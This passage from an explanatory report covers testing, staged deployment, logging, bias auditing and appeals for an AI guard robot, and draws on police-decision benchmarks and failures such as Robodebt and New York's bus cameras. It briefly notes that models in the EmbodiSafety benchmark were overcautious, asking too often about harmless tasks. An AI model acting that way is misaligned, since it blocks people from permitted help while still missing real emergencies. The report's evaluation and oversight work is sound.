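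Most tests allow only one right answer, which makes them poorly suited to assessing discretion. Kim and colleagues designed each of their episodes to have a single appropriate outcome, and acknowledge that this simplifies real situations. Experts disagree even on simpler choices. When three new experts relabelled 320 of the *EmbodiSafety* tasks, their majority view matched the reference answer for 94.0% of the single images and 91.7% of the sequences.

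The operator should keep the cases the experts disagree on, because these are the cases that need discretion. When all five experts accept the same responses, the robot must choose one of them. When they split three to two, the robot may choose either side's response or ask Sam, and the test report should list the case separately. If the experts keep disagreeing about the same word in the rule, the rule needs rewriting.

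A machine can choose the right response and still use the wrong words or movements. In sequences that called for safeguards, GPT-6 Astra's proposed handling failed 27.1% of the time even after it had identified the risk and chosen the right type of response. *NormAct* (2026) adds a useful design rule: a robot must be able to reach its goal both by following a social norm and by breaking it, so that testers can score the two separately. The station robot could clear the floor by waiting politely or by rolling towards people until they left. A test that recorded only whether the station was empty would give both the same score.

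### What the Korean police study tested

Police manuals are another source of reference answers. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) divided 1,602 Korean police manuals into 8,348 entries and used them to write 75 questions with answers. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude then answered the questions in the role of officers preparing for a shift, without seeing the manuals.

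Police experts and an AI judge rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 15 measures. The researchers kept the five that predicted overall quality and correlated with the experts' ratings: factuality, completeness, logical correctness (reaching the right conclusion), logical robustness (avoiding contradictions) and logical efficiency (avoiding needless steps).

| Score out of 5 | Manuals | Gemini | Claude | GPT-4 |
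|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.88 | 3.06 | 2.83 | 2.69 |
| Factuality | 4.15 | 2.98 | 2.72 | 2.60 |
| Readability | 3.80 | 3.84 | 3.57 | 3.59 |

The models' answers were almost as readable as the manuals but much less factual. Some contained no outright error but left out a required procedure or a warning that an arrest might be unlawful. A manager who skimmed such an answer could easily approve it.

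These models are old, and a guard robot would have its rules in front of it, so the scores probably understate what a current system could do. The study also tested only planning, which an officer does before a shift, with time to think and under less pressure than in a live encounter. The models did worst on emergency calls, the subject closest to the station robot's work, averaging 2.37, but only three of the 75 questions covered them.

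The AI judge is also a weak point. On the five retained measures, its scores correlated with the experts' ratings at only 0.32 to 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An operator can use software to sort thousands of test answers, but people should grade every answer that could involve a serious error.

### Simulated people and actors

Written test cases cannot show how a machine behaves when a person reacts to it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of the field, found no systematic tools for assessing how safely robots deal with people. It called for tests that cover children, older people and people who try to trick the robot, without exposing any of them to harm. Simulated people are one way to run such tests.

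*DeEscalWild* (Hasan, Charu and colleagues, 2026) draws material for such simulations from social media videos of police encounters. The researchers filtered 5,000 videos down to 1,500 encounters, averaging 18 minutes, and released anonymised transcripts. They then trained small language models to play the civilian so that police officers could practise with them. On 150 encounters held out of training, one of these small models imitated the civilians better than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash.

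The benchmark scores the simulated civilian, so it cannot show whether a guard robot de-escalates well. An operator could still use a similar model to play an angry passenger while people judge the robot's replies. The passenger might be unrealistically hostile, because people tend to post dramatic videos and the researchers removed encounters with too little conflict. In the benchmark, the model always responded to the real officer's words, so its score is weak evidence of how it would respond to a robot that spoke differently. The licence allows only non-commercial research, so a security company would need other recordings.

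*LUDIUS* tests how a robot behaves towards people, although the setting is a home. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, 83.5% across 750 simulated episodes. All the leading models did worst in episodes that involved several people with different needs or knowledge, a situation that is common in a station. The most frequent safety failure was trying to handle an emergency beyond the robot's abilities without fetching a responsible adult.

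That is compatible with the excessive caution in *EmbodiSafety*, because a model can ask too often about harmless tasks and still fail to ask in an emergency. Making the robot more cautious in general would therefore be a poor remedy. Kim and colleagues warn that real people may react differently from the simulated residents and that success in the benchmark does not establish reliability in the real world.

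Next, adult actors can test the robot in the closed station. They can wear headphones, answer in another language, swear at the robot or lie still. Staff should first redirect the robot's outgoing calls to a test line so that no ambulance sets off.

### How many clean trials are enough

If the robot has a probability p of making a serious error in each trial, the probability that it makes none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials with no serious errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if there are no serious errors, or about 4,700 if there is one.

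A serious error here means a decision that, if nobody corrected it, could badly hurt someone, deny them urgent help or send the police to a harmless person. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a robot with 2,000 encounters a month would make two such errors a month on average. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 encounters without a serious error, or 12 and a half years for one robot.

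Simulation can produce 3,000 trials overnight, but many of them are nearly identical, so they prove less than the formula implies. Suppose the software makes 100 versions of each of 30 stories by changing names, clothes and times. If n is the total number of trials, m is the number of versions per story and r is the correlation between their results, the effective number of trials is n / (1 + (m − 1)r). With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 59 independent ones, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

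The limit also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If no simulated passenger wears a Halloween costume or speaks through a throat device, 3,000 trials without an error provide no evidence about people who do. Graders also miss errors. If they overlook half of the serious ones, a run with no recorded errors supports a limit no lower than 6/n.

Developers can weaken the evidence further by fixing each failure and rerunning the same cases, since the robot may then pass only the cases they repaired. The operator should therefore keep a set of test cases that the vendor never sees. The count should also restart whenever the vendor replaces the language model.

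### Releasing the robot in stages

The operator can collect better evidence at the station while limiting what the robot may do. The schedule below assumes that the robot selects a warning in about 130 of its 2,000 monthly encounters.

| Stage | What the robot does | Numerical condition |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Patrols and records what it would have done | Move on after 3,000 encounters without a serious error |
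| Advice only | Sends its proposals to Sam, who acts on them or not | Move on if at most 5 of 300 proposed warnings were wrong |
| Warnings with approval | Speaks a warning after Sam approves it | Move on after 300 warnings with no injury, if Sam answered 95% of requests within three minutes |
| Warnings alone | Warns people without asking | Stay at this stage if fewer than seven warnings a month are wrong |

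The emergency button works from the first day, and even during silent running the robot tells Sam at once if anyone may be ill. Otherwise, if a man had a stroke during the test, the robot would only record that it would have helped him.

Silent running takes about six weeks. Reviewing all 3,000 encounters at three minutes each takes 150 hours, which is expensive but gives the operator a count of real cases at its own station. The robot's proposals have no effect at this stage, so reviewers can also see what happens when nobody warns a person. Many of the people the robot would have warned may leave anyway.

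In the advice stage, Sam may approve the robot's proposals out of habit, so two other employees should watch the video and choose a response before they see what the robot proposed. If 5 of 300 proposals are wrong, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3.5%.

The public first hears the robot's own warnings in the third stage. By the 3/n rule, 300 warnings without an injury show only that fewer than 1 in 100 cause one. That rate would be far too high for a station, so this condition cannot prove that the warnings are safe, but it does limit how many people the robot can hurt before somebody notices. Staff should also ask some of the people it warned whether they understood that a machine was speaking.

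At 130 warnings a month, the first three stages take about six months. If a vendor considers this too slow, several similar stations that use the same software could share the work.

Once the robot warns people on its own, staff can still review all 130 of its monthly warnings in six and a half hours. If seven or more are wrong in a month, or if any serious error occurs, the robot returns to the third stage. A robot that is wrong 2% of the time would return there by chance about once in five years. One that is wrong 10% of the time would have about a 98% chance of being sent back within a month.

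### What the log should contain

Reviewers need a record of each encounter. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would record what the robot sensed and its internal state, so that investigators could find out why it acted as it did. It would have to run continuously, because nobody knows in advance which encounters will need investigating.

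IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from an international engineers' association, defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. Separate levels are useful because a robot can keep perfect records for investigators while a passenger has no idea who operates it. A contract can require a level for each group.

Under the European Union's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must normally keep the logs these systems generate automatically for at least six months. The station robot's operator will need a log even where the Act does not require one. The example log below covers the case of the silent man on the floor.

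| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What the robot sensed | 00:14:00, adult on the floor, eyes closed, no reply to two questions |
| Rule applied | Medical sequence, with the version numbers of the rule and the software |
| Options rejected | Wait longer: he might need urgent help. Ask Sam first: this would delay the ambulance |
| Words spoken | The robot's exact words and screen text, and any reply it heard |
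| Who was told | Ambulance service, guard and Sam at 00:14:20; Sam answered at 00:14:27 |
| Outcome | Crew took him to hospital at 00:31, entered by Sam |

People have to enter the outcome, because the robot usually cannot determine whether the man was ill or asleep. Without recorded outcomes, nobody can check whether the software is well calibrated.

The log should also distinguish actions taken by a person from those triggered by a timer, because automatic acknowledgements made TfL's response times look better than they were. Reviewers should check the robot's stated reasons against the video.

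Nobody should be able to edit an entry in the record. Staff can correct a mistake by adding a new entry with their name and the time. The operator needs its own copy of the record, because a vendor with the only copy could decide what investigators see.

### Logs and privacy

If the robot saved two minutes of video for each encounter, it would collect about 67 hours a month, nearly all of it showing people who had done nothing wrong. Thieves or stalkers could misuse the footage, and the police might ask for it to trace people for unrelated reasons. But deleting it quickly also protects an operator whose robot treated somebody badly, and the person who needs the footage may not learn about it before it is deleted.

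The operator can resolve much of this conflict by keeping video and text for different periods. Staff could delete ordinary video after 30 days but keep the written entries, without names or faces, for two years. A complaint, an injury or a call to the police would stop the deletion of the relevant footage. The text needs protection too, because "man in a wheelchair, platform 2, every Tuesday at 23:10" identifies him to anyone who knows him. The system should record who opens each entry and why.

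Short deadlines for deleting video make auditing harder. The station deletes identifiable video of mischievous children the same day, so a reviewer has until the end of the shift to check how the robot treated them.

### Auditing for unequal treatment

The Ring video study found that some models' advice varied with the neighbourhood, so an operator should check whether the robot treats groups of passengers differently. Suppose it warns people in 5% of encounters with one group and 8% with another. The number of encounters needed in each group to detect this is:

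n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92] / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,060

The figure 1.96 sets the risk of a false finding at 5% when the groups' true rates are equal. The figure 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which is called its power. If the smaller group accounts for 200 encounters a month, the audit takes more than five months. Detecting a difference between 5% and 6% would take about 8,200 encounters per group, or more than three years at that rate, so small operators should pool their data.

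The robot should not guess anyone's ethnicity for the audit. Reviewers can note the apparent ethnicity of people in a random sample of videos and store only the totals. Their guesses will sometimes be wrong, which usually makes a real difference between groups look smaller. If the audit finds a difference, reviewers should compare similar cases, because one group may include more shift workers who are in the station after closing time.

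Auditors cannot compare how often a robot warns different groups if its log contains only warnings. Suppose the log lists 100 warnings to young men and 50 to older women. If the robot met 2,000 young men and 1,000 older women, it warned both groups at the same rate. If it met 1,000 of each, it warned the men twice as often. Auditors call this the denominator problem because the log omits the number of people the robot met in each group.

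Counting encounters solves only part of the problem, because an encounter is counted only when the robot flags someone. Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups walk past. The robot flags 1,000 people in the first group and warns 50 of them, and it flags 2,000 in the second and warns 100. The warning rate per encounter is 5% in both groups, but a person in the second group is twice as likely to get a warning.

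Reviewers therefore need to watch random stretches of video in which the robot flagged nobody, as well as random encounters in which it did nothing. Suppose they check 300 of these inactive encounters a month, which takes 15 hours. If 2% involved someone who needed help, they would find about six. But at the error rates assumed earlier, the threat detector misses about one real threat every two months, and the monthly samples would include one only about once a year. To find such rare events, the operator should compare the log with guards' reports, ambulance records and calls to the police.

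### What Maryland's inspector general could find

Baltimore County's schools show how much an auditor can learn from alert records. In August 2024, more than a year before the incident at Kenwood High School, a school board member asked what the district's gun-detection cameras had found. According to WYPR (2024), the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said that the system served mainly as a deterrent and that she didn't know of a way to count the people it had deterred. She offered a report on false alarms set off by objects such as water guns.

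Maryland's Inspector General for Education later carried out a much more extensive investigation, after complaints that the software was ineffective and targeted students of colour. The records made it possible to work out how many of the software's detections reached the district and how few required the police. They also showed who had received the Kenwood alert and, together with the principal's account, helped to explain how a cancelled alert had led to a police response. Matthews reports that the Inspector General put the cost of monitoring at $560,000 a year, or about $5.09 per student.

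Missing records, such as the attendance logs for staff training, limited the investigation. The district also had thousands of alerts from a network of 9,500 cameras, according to The Banner, but it could not use them to calculate what share of guns the system would detect, because alert records leave out any gun the software missed. Measuring that share would require staged tests with replica guns, with the alerts disconnected from the police.

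According to The Banner, the finding of no racial bias was based on the software's design. A comparison of false alarm rates would be stronger evidence, because a detector might still make more mistakes when a dark-skinned hand is holding a dark object. Taki Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, told WMAR that a white woman sitting there with her dog would not set off a false alarm, but a Black person walking a dog might.

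An auditor could test his claim by having a Black actor and a white actor hold the same packet of crisps in each of 100 scenes, with the same pose, place and light. Scenes in which the software flagged both actors or neither would show no difference. If it flagged only the Black actor in 15 scenes and only the white actor in three, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.

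## What automated fines show about errors and appeals

Paired tests can show that a system makes more mistakes about some people than others, but they don't help someone it has already wronged. The best evidence on how such mistakes are found and corrected comes from automated enforcement, in which a machine detects an offence and issues a penalty or debt with little human involvement. Governments have used automated enforcement for decades, and the errors have left a record of refunds, audits and court rulings.

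### Speed cameras

Speed cameras are the main success of automated fines. A 2010 review for Cochrane, a network that summarises health research, covered 35 studies of the cameras. All 28 studies that measured crashes found fewer of them after cameras were installed. Near the cameras, crashes fell by 8% to 49%, and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11% to 44%. None of the studies was a randomised trial, so, as with Hangzhou's robots, some of the improvement might have happened without the cameras.

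Speeding is well suited to automated enforcement because the camera only has to compare two numbers, once officials have set the tolerances that West Point's programmers disagreed about. Deciding whether a driver is holding a phone is harder, and the benefits are less certain. Smy reports in *Victoria's AI road cameras under fire in damning audit* that the auditor-general of the Australian state of Victoria could not determine whether AI cameras that look for phones and unfastened seatbelts had improved road safety.

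Research from Chicago also supports the argument that cameras are less biased than police officers. Wenfei Xu and colleagues reported in 2024 that on roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of the camera tickets but accounted for about 70% of police stops.

Yet the news organisation ProPublica found in 2022 that households in Chicago's majority-Black and majority-Hispanic postcodes had received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas. Both findings can be true, because Xu compared tickets with the drivers on each road, while ProPublica compared them with the households in each area. A camera can apply the same rule to every passing driver and still cost one neighbourhood more, for example if its main roads are wide and straight and encourage speeding. A flat fine also takes a larger share of income from poorer households, since $100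 is 0.4% of a $25,000 annual income but 0.1% of a $100,000 one.

Appeals cannot correct this kind of inequality, because every ticket may be accurate. The city would have to redesign the roads, move the cameras or change the fines.

### One photograph in Queensland

The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures for the state's phone and seatbelt cameras. Suppose a camera photographs a driver holding a black wallet, and software flags the wallet as a possible phone. The system crops the picture to protect privacy, and an employee of the company that runs the cameras looks at it. If this person also sees a phone, the picture goes to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two people decide whether to issue a fine. If they too mistake the wallet for a phone, the driver gets a notice and can contest it in court.

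| Stage in 2024 | Cases | Share that went further |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment by software | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| Review by the company | 2.7 million | 5% |
| Review by the state | 137,000 | 83% |
| Fine | 114,000 | Not published |

The first figure is larger than the number of vehicles because the software can assess the same photograph once for a phone and once for a seatbelt.

About 96% of the cases the software flagged did not lead to a fine. If the state had let the software issue fines at the same setting, it would have sent out nearly 2.6 million more. The software still spared people from reviewing more than 200 million cases, and the auditor explains that the company deliberately reviews many cases while the software's accuracy improves. At ten seconds each, the company's reviews would take 7,500 hours a year, or about four full-time jobs.

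The state's reviewers also rejected about 23,000, or one in six, of the cases that the company's staff had passed, so a second check by a separate organisation was well worth having.

The figures cannot show how many fines were wrong. The total of 114,000 includes fines the state later withdrew, but the audit does not count these separately or report how many drivers won in court. It also does not estimate how many of the cases the software dismissed were offences, although the transport department checks every week that the software's results match human assessments.

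The auditor mainly criticised the department for never fully assessing the system's ethical risks. The department had also not checked whether its oversight of the cameras met the state's AI policy, and it kept no central list of the AI systems it used. One reason is that the policy dates from September 2024, while the cameras had been in use since July 2021, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*.

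### New York's bus cameras

Human reviewers in New York failed to catch a mistake in automated fines because the pictures didn't show it. The city's buses carry cameras that record vehicles blocking bus lanes and stops. When a route gets the cameras, drivers are supposed to receive only warnings for the first 60 days. The MTA, which runs the buses, scheduled this period to begin on 16 September 2024 for the Bx35 route and on 30 September for the M79.

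Jalopnik's *New York City's $83 Million AI Bus Cameras* reports that the system issued about 3,800 wrongful fines on these two routes. Nearly 900 of the vehicles were legally parked, and the rest should have received warnings. The MTA blamed faulty programming. According to CarExpert's *AI fail sees thousands of drivers hit with incorrect fines*, nobody had programmed the cameras to recognise the legal parking zones along the M79's bus lane. One person said they kept getting tickets, about ten in all. Ten tickets would cost $2,000 on the scale in the City of New York's *MTA bus camera violations*, where fines rise from $50 to $250 for repeat offences within a year.

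City officials said a human reviews every violation the city's automated cameras record, more than 40,000 a day. They would not say how many people do this work or how the reviewers had missed the errors. At 30 seconds per case, the job would need more than 40 people working eight hours a day without a break. But even a careful reviewer could not tell from a photograph that the route was still in its warning period. One line of code blocking any fine before a route's start date could have caught that error.

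The MTA now says that a vehicle gets a violation for standing in a bus lane only if two buses detect it and it stays for more than five minutes. This rule protects drivers who stop briefly, but it would not have helped the people who had parked legally, because two buses with the same wrong map would make the same error.

The 3,800 errors were equivalent to only 1.3% of the 293,000 vehicles that the cameras caught blocking bus lanes that year. An operator who looked only at the citywide total could easily have missed them, but a count for each route might have shown a sudden jump on the M79. The MTA corrected the software, cancelled all the wrongful fines and refunded everyone who had paid. This was a good remedy because it also refunded drivers who had not complained.

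The agency has kept expanding the programme. It credits the cameras with making buses 5% faster in bus lanes and reducing collisions by 20%. Streetsblog NYC's *Go ACE Bus Stops Are Clearer Than Ever* (2026) reports that 40% fewer drivers were caught blocking bus stops.

### A scratched head and an ice pack

In October 2023 a Dutch camera photographed Tim Hanssen on the A2 motorway with his hand to his head. He received a €380 fine for using a phone, plus €9 in administrative costs. He said he had only been scratching his head, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 860* classifies the case as a false identification by the camera. Dutch police have said that an officer checks the camera's pictures before a fine goes out. If so, a human made the same mistake, perhaps because the software's flag led the officer to expect a phone.

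A similar case followed in July 2025. According to PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* (2025), a woman named Floortje was driving home from the dentist in 's-Hertogenbosch with an ice pack against her cheek. The fine came in her boyfriend's name because she had borrowed his car. PhoneArena's *Phone camera confusion leads to a hefty fine for this driver* adds that she obtained the photograph, which showed her phone in its holder and an object in her hand that was much too big to be a phone.

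Without the photograph, she would have had only her own account to dispute the fine. She was also lucky that the notice reached her, since a letter to a car's owner may go to someone who was not there. Two cases cannot show how common such errors are, but the number of errors will probably grow. DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that new cameras would check for phones 24 hours a day, and that prosecutors expected to issue many more fines, which had risen to €430 each.

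### Robodebt

The costliest failure, Robodebt, used no AI. The Australian scheme was launched in 2015 to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the overview of its findings.

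Australian law bases welfare benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office's records often covered a whole year, so the system spread the year's earnings evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a student works for 13 fortnights of the year at A$2,000 each, then studies for the other 13 and earns nothing. While studying, she truthfully reports no income and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 a fortnight.

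| For each fortnight of study | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit | A$500 | A$100 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights, the system would claim she owed A$5,200. Its 10% penalty would bring the total to A$5,720, although she owed nothing. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, had warned in 2017 about averaging. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

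Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and welfare records was only a reason to investigate. Officials examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the people concerned and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, the department sent up to 20,000 letters a week, and people had to disprove the debt themselves. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business.

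Officials left the compliance section's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. In the 2015 trials, only about 40% of people had made contact. Some letters went to old addresses, and when someone didn't reply, the system used the average. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process. The Royal Commission concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

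### Why the warnings failed

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to the Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing this proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

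The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available. This was right in the sense that the computer divided correctly, but checking the arithmetic could not show that the rule itself was unlawful. Ministers then used the report to answer their critics.

People who appealed to a tribunal sometimes won because its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department then corrected the individual case and went on using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal by the department would have made them public, but the department did not appeal. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the official in charge of the department's internal reviews admitted she had never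 read an important 2017 tribunal ruling.

In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but officials never asked for the final version. When a woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. Even a successful challenge could therefore help protect the scheme. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, about five years after the first legal warning. By then, a second court case and advice from the Solicitor-General had left it little choice.

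The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.75 billion in debts. Officials had predicted that the first stage of the scheme would save about A$1.1 billion, but it has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). In June 2026 the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million paid in 2022. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to finish by March 2027 and the individually assessed ones to start only in mid-2028, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

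### What an appeal needs

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review and a plain-language explanation of the process. It also recommended that outside experts be able to examine the rules, and that the welfare agency not pursue a debt while somebody is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows this.

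School bus camera programmes in two American counties show what can go wrong even after an authority dismisses violations. In Miami-Dade County, thousands of violations were dismissed because of faulty paperwork, but nobody told the drivers, the Miami Herald reports. In Suffolk County, New York, officials dismissed nearly 90% of 9,000 contested tickets after a court ruling, Newsday reported. The dismissals covered only contested tickets, because drivers who had simply paid had no open case to dismiss.

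The station robot may not fine anyone, but Sam can order people out based on its reports. If managers also keep a list of banned people, one mistaken report could keep someone out for months. The table lists what the station owes anyone who wants to challenge such a decision.

| Requirement | What happened elsewhere | At the station |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Robodebt letters went to old addresses | The person gets a card with a case number before leaving |
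| Reasons | Debt notices did not explain the calculation | The station states the rule and the facts it relied on |
| Evidence | A photograph showed that the "phone" was an ice pack | The person can watch the video, with other faces blurred |
| A human who can reverse it | New York's reviewers missed 3,800 errors | A manager other than Sam can cancel the order or ban |
| Deadline | Robodebt compensation will run past 2027 | A ban ends automatically if nobody answers within ten working days |
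| Linked records | Miami drivers never heard of the dismissals | Everyone who received the report gets the correction, including the police |
| Similar cases | The department fixed one debt and kept the rule | Staff search the log for other decisions with the same cause |

The station has to prove that its decision was right, because it has the video and the log and the passenger has neither. The card should also give the date when staff will delete the video, since a complaint made before then will preserve it.

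To search for similar cases, someone has to identify the kind of mistake. If Sam misheard one passenger, correcting that case may be enough. But if the software had the wrong closing time for Saturdays, every order that relied on it was wrong. The log records which version of the rule applied, so staff can find those orders quickly. The manager should be able to suspend the rule the same day, without waiting for a second complaint.

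Easy appeals will attract some people who know they were in the wrong, and a few will succeed. But a slow or confusing process mostly discourages people who are ill, busy or bad at paperwork, whether or not they are right. The operator also learns less about its own mistakes.

### When there is no ticket

A wrongly fined driver has a document with a date, an amount and an address to write to, but a woman whom Sam wrongly sends out of the station at midnight has only her own account of what happened. She may not know who operates the robot or whether a person was involved. By the time anybody answers her complaint, she has spent the night somewhere else and it is too late for a manager to let her back in.

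The most useful appeal therefore takes place before she leaves. Anyone Sam tells to go should be able to ask for a second employee and wait inside for up to five minutes while that person decides. If a quarter of the 60 people Sam orders out each month asked for this, it would take at most 75 minutes of staff time a month. Some would ask only to stay warm for five more minutes, but that is a minor drawback. Staff can refuse the wait if the person is hurting or threatening someone.

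People also leave when nobody has ordered them to. The robot's warning may be enough to send a nervous passenger into the street, and a talking camera may make someone on the pavement move on. The robot should show the case number, a telephone number and the operator's name on its screen during every warning. A fixed camera can have the telephone number and operator's name on a sign, and the time and place will be enough to find the recording. Nobody should have to give a name to complain, because a homeless person or an undocumented migrant may fear the consequences. People should also be able to complain in person, since many of those sent out of a station at night have no working phone.

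Even with these measures, most mistakes will produce no complaint. Suppose Sam wrongly orders out three of the 60 people each month, or 5%, and one in ten of those wrongly ordered out complains. The station would hear of a mistake about once every three months, and a manager could easily believe the system was almost perfect. A manager should therefore watch the video of all 60 orders, which takes three hours a month at three minutes each, and treat any mistake as if the person had complained.

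The remedy depends on what the person lost. If the woman missed the last train because of the order, the station should pay for her taxi as well as apologise. If the station does not know who she is, staff can put up a notice where the robot works, admitting the mistake, giving its date and time, and explaining how to claim.
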